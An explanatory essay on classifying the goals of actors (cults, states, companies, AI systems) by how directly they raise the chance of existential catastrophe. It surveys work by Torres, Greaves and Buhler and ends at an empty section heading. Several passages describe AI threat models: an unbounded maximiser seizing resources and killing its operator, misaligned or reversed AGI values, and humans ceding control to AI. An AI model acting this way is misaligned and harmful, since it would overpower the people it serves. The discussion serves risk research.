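# Which actor goals raise the probability of existential catastrophe, and how to classify them

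## Actors, goals and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or permanently ruins most of it. Research on such events has mostly focused on physical causes, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A smaller body of work examines the goals of the people and organisations behind the weapons and machines. A cult may want everyone dead. A government may want to win a war, which may then escalate out of control. A company may only want to reach a market before its rivals. Each of these goals could raise the probability of a catastrophe in a very different way.

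### What counts as a catastrophe

The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and calls only those that are both global and terminal "existential". His definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It excludes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

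In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms of existential catastrophe. Extinction leaves a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation and no way to rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form that nobody can change.

The chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, from the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's standard unnecessarily strict because it puts events that cause suffering across the planet in a lesser class. The scheme does classify them this way, though Bostrom says that an endurable disaster can still be extremely serious. The standard is strict in order to single out losses that no later generation can repair.

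A harder problem lies in the word "potential". Ord's short definition, as Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes it, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves tries this out on a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of falling one day. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed nothing, because the good future remains possible. That seems wrong. Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. On this approach an event is an existential catastrophe when

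E(before) − E(event) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

E(before) is the expected value of humanity's future before the event, E(event) is its expected value if the event happens, and E(extinction) is its value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. α is some large fraction; Greaves suggests 90 per cent but would also accept 50. Suppose a free future is worth 100, and extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth 0. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling then has an expected value of 1. It destroys 99 per cent of the value at stake, so it counts as a catastrophe at either threshold.

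The formula depends on the assumption that early extinction would be very bad. Greaves acknowledges this and notes that some philosophers disagree. Some give preventing suffering a strong priority over creating happiness, and others hold that humans harm other species so much that our early extinction would be a gain. This disagreement matters more in a study of goals than in a study of asteroids, because some people who want humanity to end want it for these reasons and believe they would be preventing a catastrophe.

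An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself. War between great powers is the usual example. Humanity recovered from both world wars, but another could undermine cooperation against other dangers, speed up the development of new weapons, or leave civilisation too weak to withstand a later disaster. Many more actors want something that acts as a risk factor, such as victory over a rival, than want an existential catastrophe.

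### Actors and what they want

An actor, or agent, is anything that can choose what it does. Torres (2016) adds in *Agential Risks* that it does not matter what an agent is made of, so the word applies to a person, a cult, a state, a company, or an AI system capable enough to make decisions in pursuit of its own goals.

A goal is a state of the world that an actor would bring about if it could, such as an independent country for a separatist movement. An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is and ought to be, which people use to form and justify goals. One example is biocentrism, the view that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature. Most people who hold it are peaceful, but a few have concluded from it that there should be far fewer humans, or none.

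Goals can also be classified as terminal or instrumental. An actor pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A ruler whose terminal goal is glory may want a larger army only because conquest brings glory. The harm often comes from the instrumental goal. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked, although its terminal goal doesn't involve killing anyone. The distinction matters for prevention because an actor may give up an instrumental goal when someone offers a safer way to the same end, while a terminal goal leaves much less room for bargaining.

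### Why study goals as well as technologies

Torres complained in 2016 that researchers described dangerous technologies in detail but said almost nothing about who would use them. They mentioned "psychopaths", "terrorists" and "malevolent governments" in passing, without explaining how these groups differ. Torres proposed treating the technology and its user as a pair, called an "agent-tool coupling". Torres defines a tool as any technology that an agent can use to achieve its ends, and argues that its destructive potential becomes real only when it is coupled with an agent.

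The argument for this rests on a thought experiment. World X has many technologies that could annihilate its dominant species, but that species is compassionate and almost never resorts to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its dominant species loves war. World Y is more likely to destroy itself, even though counting only the weapons would make X seem more dangerous. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) retold the comparison for a wider public and specified how many people have access to a world-destroying weapon: virtually every citizen of the peaceful world, but only a quarter of the population in the violent one. Torres still concluded that the violent world is more likely to destroy itself.

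The two worlds are deliberately extreme, and real societies differ far less than pacifists and psychopaths do. The comparison therefore shows that the number of weapons alone doesn't determine how dangerous a world is, but not how much agents matter in ours. Torres also raises the objection that technology seems a better thing to study than agents, because humans have changed little in the past 30,000 years while their technologies have changed dramatically. Torres replies that studying agents suggests extra ways to reduce risk. One is "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or genetic engineering to increase empathy, which remains speculative. A more practical suggestion is to study the links between types of agent and types of technology, which could help government agencies focus their counter-terrorism work.

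Even if human nature is stable, goals and movements change. According to Torres, the Islamic State built itself up in the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, and by 2016 had become the richest and most powerful terrorist organisation in history. A change of government can change a nuclear-armed state's goals even faster, without any change in its arsenal.

### Error and terror

Torres classifies catastrophes that an agent intends as "terror" and those that an agent causes by accident as "error". The distinction concerns only intentions, and an error can kill as many people as a deliberate attack. The main danger is error in the peaceful world X and terror in the warlike world Y.

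Torres expects far more agents to be capable of causing a catastrophe by accident than would ever do so on purpose. Most states and political militants have goals that require humanity to go on existing. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Accidents need no motive, and a small chance of error per person could quickly add up. Suppose that 500 people, in a world of 10 billion, each have access to a button that would destroy everything, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody presses it in a given decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so disaster is more than 99 per cent likely within ten years.

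The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The figure falls to about 39 per cent with 50 people instead of 500, and to about 5 per cent with 500 people who are each a hundred times more careful. The example is a good reason to worry about wide access to such a device, but it provides no evidence about whether one will exist.

"Error" is also a very broad category. It includes a laboratory accident in which nobody wished anyone harm. It also includes a state that launches nuclear missiles to gain regional power and misjudges how many it would take to cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate and harvests after a nuclear war. That state intended to kill many people but didn't foresee how far the destruction would go. These cases differ greatly for a study of goals, because a less aggressive aim would have prevented the second disaster but not the first.

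Bostrom had similarly noticed that states that keep large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert accept a risk of accidental war in pursuit of their military aims. A state can even gain an advantage by deliberately making its own systems riskier, since opponents have reason to fear a threat that nobody fully controls. An accident under those conditions would still result indirectly from a state's goals.

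### Malevolent actors and well-meaning ones

A risk-conducive preference is a goal that would make existential catastrophe more likely if its holder achieved it, whatever the holder's motives. A government may sincerely want less crime and achieve this through surveillance so complete that no opposition can ever form again. Negative utilitarians, who believe that morality aims only to minimise suffering, may want all life to end out of compassion. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that their view seems to recommend a "world-exploder", as Torres recounts. These two preferences differ greatly in how directly they lead to catastrophe. One scheme uses this difference to sort risk-conducive preferences into those whose fulfilment is the catastrophe (order 0), those whose fulfilment makes it significantly more likely (order 1) and those that contribute only indirectly (order 2 and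 above).

A malevolent actor, by contrast, is someone disposed to harm others, with traits such as sadism or psychopathy. Many cruel people have no ambitions beyond their household or workplace and so pose no threat to humanity as a whole. Some actors, such as a sadistic dictator who wants to rule forever, are malevolent and also have risk-conducive preferences. Some writers apply "malevolent actor" to anyone with such a preference, while explaining in a note that they do not mean to accuse these people of wishing evil. This wider usage is convenient, but it can obscure the fact that some of these people mean well, such as an official who only wants safer streets.

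The case for giving malevolence special attention comes mainly from David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They focus on four traits that psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad": Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits are unlikely to affect the long-term future unless they rise to power, but they often do, and Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot and several other dictators. They suggest that such people may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders, since Machiavellianism and narcissism often bring a strong desire for power and could help people get it. If so, it would be worth learning to detect these traits and to keep people who have them out of powerful positions. The historical evidence is weaker than the list of names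 suggests, because a list of murderous dictators leaves out callous leaders who did little damage, and it can't be used to separate the effect of a ruler's personality from that of the ideology and institutions that gave him his opportunity.

### A short history of the idea

Torres traces the study of existential risk to a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie, and Bostrom defined the term in 2002. Research on the agents who might cause such a catastrophe became a separate literature only in 2016, when Torres called for a subfield of "agential riskology". In two 2018 papers, Torres developed a framework for identifying people who would destroy the world if they could, and collected examples. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann focused on leaders rather than lone attackers. Two posts on an online forum extended the subject to advanced AI in 2023. The first argued that keeping malevolent people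 from controlling such systems deserves separate work. The second answered the first's call for a better account of whom to worry about, and introduced the term "risk-conducive preference". Work from 2026 examines who shapes global risk, as well as ideological fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a readiness to use any means.

The literature on this subject is small and partly informal. Torres's 2016 paper appeared in a peer-reviewed electronic journal. Two self-described junior researchers wrote the post that introduced risk-conducive preferences. They had read one earlier piece on the subject and spent about five days on the post, at roughly four hours a day. They presented it as initial thoughts and asked for criticism. They based their categories on examples and intuition, not on a survey of real actors.

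## Sorting goals by how directly they lead to catastrophe

The division of risk-conducive preferences into orders comes from the 2023 EA Forum post *Assessing the Dangerousness of Malevolent Actors in AGI Governance: A Preliminary Exploration*, by two junior researchers. The researchers wanted to know which actors would be most dangerous if they gained control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They proposed judging each actor by its preferences, its willingness to act on them and its resources, and they applied the orders only to the preferences.

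One author later commented that five days had been too short for the work, and that the part on preferences was longer than its importance justified. The scheme is still worth examining closely because it rests on a useful question: if an actor got exactly what it wanted, how far would the world be from catastrophe?

### The three orders

The researchers list three order 0 preferences, whose full realisation would directly cause an existential catastrophe. The first is for humanity to go extinct, which some people want in order to protect other species or to end suffering. The second is for certain values to hold indefinitely, which some religious extremists and authoritarian governments want because they assume those values are perfect. The third is for civilisation to disappear so that nobody could rebuild it, even if people later wished to. The researchers knew of no prominent example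 of this third preference that didn't also involve fixing values permanently.

An order 1 preference would significantly increase the chance of catastrophe if its holder achieved it. A radical cut in the human population could lead to a collapse without recovery. So could ending civilisation, which some anti-capitalist terrorist groups and some advocates of a return to tribal life want. A preference for conflict could lead to extinction through global war. A preference for organising civilisation in one particular way could lead to value lock-in, where one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it.

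Order 2+ covers preferences that contribute less directly. Winning elections or reducing crime may change how a society works, and the new arrangement could become permanent. Destroying a nation or winning a war could help start a global conflict. Increasing profit could lead one organisation to grow without limit at the expense of everything else people value.

War appears in both of the last two classes because actors can want it for different reasons. An actor that values conflict for its own sake needs a war to be satisfied, whereas a government that wants to win a war would usually prefer that the enemy surrender without fighting.

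### Turning the definitions into a procedure

The researchers' definitions imply a procedure that other people could repeat:

1. State the goal as a condition of the world, including whom it covers and how long it must last.
2. Suppose that the actor has fully achieved it.
3. Ask whether that condition is already an existential catastrophe. If so, the goal belongs to order 0.
4. If not, list the further events that would have to follow before a catastrophe occurred. One further event means order 1, and two or more mean order 2+.

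The researchers never say how many events separate the classes, so the numbers in step 4 are an interpretation of "directly" and "indirectly". Six test goals illustrate the procedure.

| Goal | The world if the actor succeeds | What must still happen | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| End humanity to stop suffering | No humans remain | Nothing | 0 |
| Enforce one creed for ever | Everyone lives under rules that nobody can change | Nothing | 0 |
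| Win a war at any cost | The enemy has surrendered | The victory sets off a wider war, and that war destroys civilisation | 2+ |
| Cut crime | Few people commit crimes | The state turns its policing powers on all opposition, and its rule becomes global and permanent | 2+ |
| Lead the AI market | One company outsells its rivals | Someone deploys an unsafe system, safeguards fail, and humanity can't recover | 2+ |
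| Maximise a score (an AI system) | The score is as high as possible | Nothing, or a long chain of events, depending on the score | 0 or 2+ |

The first goal is the easiest to classify if we assume that early extinction would be very bad. Greaves notes that people who reject this assumption would probably still count some other outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology, as existential catastrophes. They would move the first goal out of order 0 but keep the second there. A goal's order therefore depends on the values of the person classifying it, not on what the goal's holder thinks of the outcome.

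An actor's classification also depends on which of its goals the analyst writes down. If an actor wants to end humanity in order to stop suffering, only the instrumental goal of ending humanity belongs to order 0. The terminal goal, stopping suffering, could also be met in a world full of happy people.

The creed goal is order 0 because it covers everyone "for ever". In one of the researchers' opening scenarios, the Chinese government develops AGI and uses it to make its ideology permanent, which they record as a national lock-in. That would be a grave loss, but most of humanity would remain free to live differently, so a further event would have to extend the lock-in to the rest of the world. The creed's content also matters, since a very tolerant one might preserve most of what could make the future good, even if nobody could ever repeal it.

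For the AI company, the chain is much longer than the table suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace an illustrative path from a hazardous use or behaviour of AI to an existential outcome. The hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to intervene, a catastrophe strikes civilisation, and efforts to survive or recover from it fail. They insist that each transition needs its own argument, because evidence of severe harm isn't evidence of extinction. They also describe a slower path with fewer stages, in which people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. The company's success could contribute to either path, so the number of steps between its goal and catastrophe can vary.

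### Two definitions of order 1

Order 1 has two definitions. One is based on the size of the effect and covers preferences that would "significantly increase" the chance of catastrophe. The other is based on position in a chain of causes and covers preferences that would be direct risk factors, meaning that they make it more likely that someone's order 0 preference comes true.

A direct risk factor can add less to the total danger than an indirect one. A brief border war between two nuclear-armed states is a direct risk factor, but it may add very little. A global surveillance system might add a great deal, even if several political changes must happen before anyone can use it to rule permanently.

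The second definition also has a gap, because a nuclear war between two governments that both wanted to survive could end civilisation without fulfilling anyone's order 0 preference. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) allows for such cases. It classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by who, "if anyone", is primarily responsible. Replacing "order 0 preference" with "existential catastrophe" in the definition of order 1 would close the gap with no real drawback.

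Separating size from position takes more work, but Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a model. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, including order. Mass unemployment caused by AI is a first-order effect, and the political instability that follows is a second-order effect. Chin records separately whether anyone intended the harm, whether it reaches third parties, and whether it follows a simple path or emerges from feedback in a complex system. The 2023 scheme counts from a fulfilled goal rather than from the first effect of an AI risk, but it would still help to use its orders only for position and estimate size separately.

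Adding dimensions makes a classification more complex. Chin's seven dimensions, with two or three possible values each, allow 192 combinations. Adding only an estimate of size to the three orders is far more manageable, though it requires a judgement that the original scheme does not.

The border between orders 0 and 1 isn't sharp either. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it goes extinct, and achieving some goal would raise the chance of immediate extinction from almost nothing to 95 per cent. The expected value of the future would then fall to about 5. On Greaves's preferred definition, which is based on the loss of expected value, that fall is already an existential catastrophe, even though everyone is still alive. On this definition, a goal that makes extinction likely enough counts as order 0 rather than order 1.

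Greaves also considers an outcome-based definition, which counts an event only if it actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Nobody can be certain beforehand which events will qualify, but that is less of a problem in this procedure because the analyst can suppose that the goal comes true and that a permanent regime really is permanent. The definition therefore separates the two orders. It also puts a goal that makes extinction 95 per cent likely in the same class as one that makes it 5 per cent likely, which is another reason to estimate size separately.

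### The same actors in two classes

Religious extremists and governments appear among the examples for both order 0 and order 1 because the scheme sorts preferences, and one actor can have many of them. Outsiders often can't observe which order a preference belongs to. For example, a government's desire to organise society around its doctrine belongs to order 1, but it belongs to order 0 if the government wants the arrangement to last indefinitely, and its laws and speeches might be identical in either case.

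Greaves describes an extreme case of this uncertainty. A dictatorship takes over the world and advanced AI makes its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping to overthrow it. Even after the dictators have achieved their goal, most people can't tell whether they live in an order 0 or an order 1 world. It would be even harder to estimate the rulers' intentions before they take power.

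The best available fix is to label only goals, not groups, and to record each goal's scope and duration. If the duration is unknown, the entry can be conditional, with order 0 if the actor wants permanence and order 1 otherwise. A security agency would find this less convenient than a list of dangerous groups, because it has to decide which groups to watch.

It would also remove some poor examples. The researchers list any religious tradition with strong connections to nature and the Earth under the removal of civilisation. But a community that wants to farm its own land without machines does not plan to take hospitals and power stations away from everyone else, so it does not belong in order 1 once the scope of its goal is clear. The researchers' own heading covers only actors who prefer to remove civilisation, and most such traditions do not.

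### Goals with and without a stopping point

"Fully realised" has a clear meaning when a goal is bounded. A city that wants to cut burglaries by a third can reach its target and stop. An open-ended goal, such as having as little crime as possible, has no such stopping point. Taken literally, it would be fully realised only in a world with no crime, and the surest ways to achieve that are to control everyone completely or to have no people. The goal would then belong to order 0, like the doomsday cult's.

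The researchers avoid this result by assigning crime reduction to order 2+ as an ordinary policy. But the danger they describe comes from extreme measures to monitor and control the population, which suggests a much less ordinary version of the goal. They do the same with elections, where they worry about an "overly strong" preference to win. In these cases, how far an actor would push a goal matters more than what the goal is.

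An AI system that needs 90 per cent on a test can finish its task, but if its score has no ceiling, more computing power might always help, as with Bostrom's machine that consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the drawbacks of acquiring resources can outweigh the benefits, and that training a system with rewards doesn't prove that it will try to maximise those rewards once deployed. Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, uses a narrower definition that excludes goals such as making paperclips, which he thinks lead less directly to catastrophe.

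An analyst can rate an open-ended goal twice, once at the level that would probably satisfy the actor and once at the extreme. For a mayor who wants less crime, the first rating is the sensible default, because the mayor has many other goals and wants the residents alive and free enough to vote. The extreme version deserves more weight for a machine with a single objective, or a ruler who has already removed every limit on the police. Weighing the two ratings requires knowing the actor's other goals. An analyst who doesn't know them and always assumes the worst will put almost every ambition in order 0, so the classes will no longer separate more dangerous goals from less dangerous ones.

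### Counting steps and estimating probabilities

A goal three steps from catastrophe can be more dangerous than a goal one step away. The probability that a particular chain runs to its end is

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability that a step happens, given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that one fulfilled goal needs a single further event with a probability of 1 per cent. Another needs three events, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The first leads to catastrophe with a probability of 1 per cent and the second with a probability of 12.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but nothing in the scheme prevents real cases from looking like this.

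The count also changes with the level of detail. An analyst could treat "the government makes its rule permanent" as one event, or as two in which the government first disables its courts and then defeats the last organised opposition. If the single event has a probability of 25 per cent, the two smaller ones might have 50 per cent each. The combined probability is the same, but the goal moves from order 1 to order 2+.

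A single chain of steps also leaves out alternative routes. Buhler sets out the conditions for a malevolent actor to cause a catastrophe with AGI as a combination of required steps and alternative routes. The actor might build its own system, hold an authorised position at a leading laboratory, or gain control through an outside attack. Each additional required step makes catastrophe less likely, while each additional route makes it more likely. Ten independent routes with a probability of 2 per cent each would give a combined probability of about 18 per cent, so the length of one route is not enough to estimate the overall risk.

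Order 2+ has no natural outer limit, either. Its list ends with any other preference that might make risks from AI or biology more likely. In Greaves's extreme example, helping somebody cross the road changes which people are later born, and a century afterwards one of the results is a permanent dictatorship. Nearly any goal could contribute to catastrophe by a route like that. Greaves suggests counting a chain of causes only if it is reasonably predictable or would survive small changes in the starting conditions. This requirement would work here too, but it excludes real dangers that nobody has yet foreseen.

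Some fulfilled goals make catastrophe less likely. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an existential security factor as the converse of a risk factor, a condition that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. Lower crime could make a society more stable and better able to handle a crisis. Victory in a war could remove a government that was about to start a larger one. A count of steps towards disaster can't register this, whereas a difference between two probabilities can:

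change in risk = P(catastrophe if the goal is achieved) − P(catastrophe if it isn't)

A positive result means the goal is risk-conducive, and a negative result means achieving it would make people safer. The formula accounts for every route at once and gives the same answer however finely the analyst divides the steps.

Its weakness is the quality of the estimates. War is one of the best-studied dangers, yet 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of between 0.05 and 2 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century, a 40-fold range. Estimates of the long-term effects of a crime policy would be worse.

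### Failed attempts and harmful means

The orders describe the world after an actor has succeeded, but most people who want to end humanity will fail. Suppose that a cult has one chance in a million of killing everyone, and that a failed attack has one chance in 10,000 of starting a war that ends civilisation. About 99 per cent of the danger then comes from failed attacks, so we learn almost nothing about how the catastrophe would probably happen from knowing that the goal belongs to order 0.

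Means can matter just as much. In another of the researchers' opening scenarios, the Russian government fears defeat in a war, gains access to parts of an AGI and uses it in a desperate attack on the world. They record the preference as winning a war and the outcome as global destruction. Their later list puts winning a war in order 2+. Both entries make sense because the harm comes from the attack, not from victory. The words "at any cost" may be the most dangerous part of the test goal, even though they don't change the outcome it aims for, a world in which the enemy has surrendered.

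In the AI market, judging a goal only by what happens if it is achieved could make a goal that raises risk appear to lower it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that developers who care about safety may still release systems early, or test them less, because they expect to fall behind. That pressure exists while several companies compete. A company with a secure lead might be able to slow down, which would remove some of the danger created by pursuing that lead, but it might not choose to. Competition also doesn't always make companies careless, since legal liability and customers' demand for reliable products can make them more careful.

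The framework covers extreme methods under willingness. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the orders, but it means that nobody should rank actors by the orders alone. A fuller assessment would separately rate the risk from each goal if the actor succeeds, the risk if the attempt fails, and the risk from the methods the actor is likely to use. This triples the work, and the last two ratings require information about the actor that the wording of the goal doesn't provide.

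### Three classes or a continuous scale

The researchers say that risk-conducive preferences lie on a spectrum, with extinction at one end, widespread destruction around the middle and widespread destabilisation towards the other end. They don't assign numbers to these positions. The three orders simplify this spectrum.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) makes a strong general case against such simplifications. It discusses 24 problems with the tables that organisations use to rate risks as low, medium or high. These tables use ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are. The problems include range compression, where very different risks receive the same label, and risk inversion, where the smaller risk receives the higher rank. The orders have both problems. Order 2+ includes both a local crime policy and a war between great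 powers, and the chains of one and three steps above are an example of inversion. Krisper recommends replacing these tables with fully quantitative methods.

On the other hand, people have to make the ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, used a small number of severity levels. It left out a level that would have closed a gap in its scale, on the grounds that adding it would make the task more demanding without a proportionate gain in precision. Experts who would struggle with one more level are unlikely to give meaningful percentages for the consequences of a religious movement's success.

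A continuous scale is better in principle for comparing goals, because it solves the problems of step counting and range compression. It doesn't help with vague goals, hidden intentions or the harm that failed attempts cause, and it can make a guess look like a measurement unless the number comes with a range. The three orders remain useful for the narrower purpose of describing the route from a goal to a catastrophe and showing where someone might interrupt it.

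A short entry for each goal can combine its order and its probability. The entry for winning a war at any cost would list order 2+ if the actor wins, with a wider war as the next event to prevent. It would also note that a government facing defeat might be only one decision away from catastrophe. The probability would be a range, probably at least as wide as the one 80,000 Hours gives for war in general.

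## Sorting goals by motive, aim and intention

Two people might both want humanity to die out, one because she can't bear human suffering and the other because he hates people. Both goals belong to order 0, but only the first person might drop her plan if someone found a way to end suffering without killing anyone. Several other schemes capture differences like this by sorting actors and goals by why someone would cause a catastrophe, what exactly that person would do to the world, or whether anyone would intend it.

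### The doomsday button

Torres starts by asking who would press a "doomsday button" on purpose if everyone on Earth could reach one.

In Torres's account, an agent who wants extinction must be both suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on its own survival after the catastrophe, and omnicidal, wanting every other human to die. Extinction would kill whoever causes it, so anyone who knowingly causes it accepts their own death. These conditions rule out nearly all states and political militants, and even most suicide bombers, who die so that their group can live on.

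Torres uses "stagnation" for any permanent and severe loss short of extinction, including a collapse without recovery and an unending tyranny. An agent who wants stagnation may be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, but not both, since then nobody would be left. Someone could cripple civilisation permanently without wanting to kill anyone, and could expect to live in what remained. Torres's example is Marvin Heemeyer, who wrecked buildings in a Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004, after a zoning dispute that had lasted years. Residents who sympathised with him said he tried not to injure anyone, and he was the only person to die. Torres asks what a man like that might do if his grudge were against civilisation.

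The two properties don't quite fit the outcomes. An omnicidal agent who wants to survive would leave one person or a handful alive. Under Torres's definitions this is stagnation, but a lone survivor can't continue the species, so extinction would follow within a lifetime. Torres also considers a button that would sterilise everyone, and thinks one violent environmentalist would probably have pressed it. Pressing it would also cause extinction, but nobody would die early, so the person wouldn't have to be suicidal in any ordinary sense. A superintelligent machine could also survive human extinction.

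A looser condition avoids most of these problems. It requires only that a person who knowingly chooses extinction accept that eventually no humans will be left, including themselves and any descendants. This still excludes the nationalist, whose cause depends on later generations being there to enjoy it.

### Types of agent

With the button in mind, Torres lists five types of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose: superintelligent machines, "idiosyncratic actors" with a private grievance, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres includes rogue states because they might cause stagnation, since a regime that values its own survival might still want to rule the world for ever. A few months later, Torres added negative utilitarians, who would become dangerous only once small groups could obtain powerful enough weapons.

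The types are useful mainly for deciding whom to watch, because an actor's motive partly indicates what would tempt them. In Torres's examples, someone who wants to end suffering has reason to reject any attack that would leave many injured survivors, and someone who wants to end industrial civilisation but not the species has reason to reject one that would kill everybody.

Real groups are hard to classify, though. In August 2016 Torres cited the Islamic State as an apocalyptic movement that advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". In December Torres grouped it with the Irish Republican Army as an organisation whose goals require humanity to survive, because total destruction would prevent Muslim control of the Middle East. The group had both a prophecy about the end of the world and a territory to govern. Its type depends on which of these would have guided it in a crisis, and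 outsiders' descriptions of its motives aren't enough to determine that.

Torres's list inspired Turchin to draw a larger one, *The map of agents which may create x-risks*. It adds superpowers, which Turchin thinks created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, because they lead AGI development. It also adds blackmailers, who might build a doomsday weapon to make demands of the whole world, perhaps for good ends. Blackmailers are an awkward case for the button test because they would much rather not press the button, but might if the world refused their demands.

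Turchin colours the agents by whether they exist, whether they are willing and whether they have the means:

- Superpowers and "arrogant scientists" exist and already have dangerous technology.
- Some groups exist and want to end the world but lack the technology.
- Blackmailers are possible, in that their values are consistent, but none exist yet.
- Children with biology kits and hackers who use AI would become dangerous only after a technological breakthrough.

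Many agents fit none of these groups and stay white on the map. The willing group includes the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, but it shouldn't if "willing" means willing to force extinction on others. As Torres points out, the movement rejects violence and coercion. It wants humans to choose to stop having children, so its supporters would have no reason to press a button that took the choice away.

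Alongside the map, Turchin challenges the whole study of motives by arguing that once dangerous technology is widespread, only the number of people who have it will matter, not what each of them wants. Bostrom develops a similar worry in his "vulnerable world" hypothesis. But how careful each person is also matters. In the earlier example of 500 people with access to a world-destroying button, making each of them a hundred times more careful cut the risk per decade from over 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. Turchin accepts something close to this and recommends both reducing the number of agents and improving their morality and intelligence.

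### Four aims

A motive is an actor's reason for wanting to do something terrible, and an aim is the terrible thing itself. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts dangerous actors by four aims: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilisation, starting worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many actors have only one of these as their ultimate goal, but an actor can combine them.

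Torres calls aims "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that an actor's motive gives little information about its aim. For example, of three environmentalists who think humans are ruining the planet, one may want far fewer people, another may want to dismantle industry, and a third may want humans to go extinct. The same aim can also come from different motives, since people can want extinction out of compassion, hatred or love of nature.

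Strict independence would require that

P(aim | motive) = P(aim)

for every pair, so that learning someone's motive never changed the odds of any aim. That is clearly too strong. Negative utilitarianism points almost entirely towards extinction, since a war or a collapse would leave people alive to suffer in the ruins. A belief in a final battle points towards war. Torres supports the scheme with historical examples under each aim, which can show that motives and aims combine in many ways but not how often each combination occurs. "Largely" is therefore about as much as the evidence allows.

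It is still worth distinguishing actors who want human extinction from those who want an apocalyptic war, because the two are easy to confuse. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a report on a 2023 conference of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, contrasts Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who killed on an enormous scale but didn't want to end all human life, with people who did. It gives Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as an example of someone who wanted extinction. But according to the same report, Asahara hoped for a nuclear war that a faithful few would survive, which makes his aim apocalyptic war rather than extinction.

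The four aims are all forms of destruction, so they also leave out a ruler who wants to control everyone forever. Torres's 2016 typology did include such a ruler, under rogue states.

### Harm valued for its own sake

Buhler draws the narrowest boundary. His term "X-risk-conducive preference" covers much less than the similar-sounding "risk-conducive preference". It means something like valuing punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm as a terminal goal, so it excludes a machine whose only goal is paperclips.

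The boundary suits Buhler's purpose of working out how a malevolent person could influence an AGI, but it has an odd result elsewhere. Read literally, his definition includes someone who wants everyone dead out of hatred but excludes someone who wants to end humanity to stop suffering, because the latter values death only as a means, even though that goal is order 0.

Buhler adds a second class, "quasi" preferences, which are somewhat malevolent but can't cause a long-term catastrophe by themselves. One example might be a wish to see a particular group of criminals suffer. Such a preference can become catastrophic only if its holder tries to give it to an AGI and one of three further things then happens.

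The AGI might work out what the person would want if they knew more and thought for longer, rather than adopt the preference as it stands. Researchers call this coherent extrapolated volition. The process might turn a grudge against a few people into a general principle that wrongdoers should suffer, and apply it everywhere. It might equally well remove the grudge, since many people regret wanting revenge once they have thought about it.

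Alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match those its designers intended, could also fail. The system might learn a distorted version of the person's values that is worse than the original, for example one without the person's limits on who deserves punishment or for how long.

The remaining route is reversal. Here the person doesn't carefully pass on any values, but tries to produce the opposite of a benevolent system. Suppose that the benevolent system wants to maximise total wellbeing,

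W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the wellbeing of one person. A system with the reversed goal maximises −W, and so wants as many people as possible to be as miserable as possible. Buhler notes that this works only if the original system cares about wellbeing and cares more when more people are affected. The opposite of a system that only wants to give accurate answers would be a liar, which is a much smaller problem.

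These routes weaken the case for screening out only people with openly catastrophic goals, though Buhler gives no probabilities for any of them. He suggests the same breakdown applies to conflict between AGIs, with strong and weak conflict-seeking preferences replacing the full and "quasi" classes.

### Intended harm, side effects and nature

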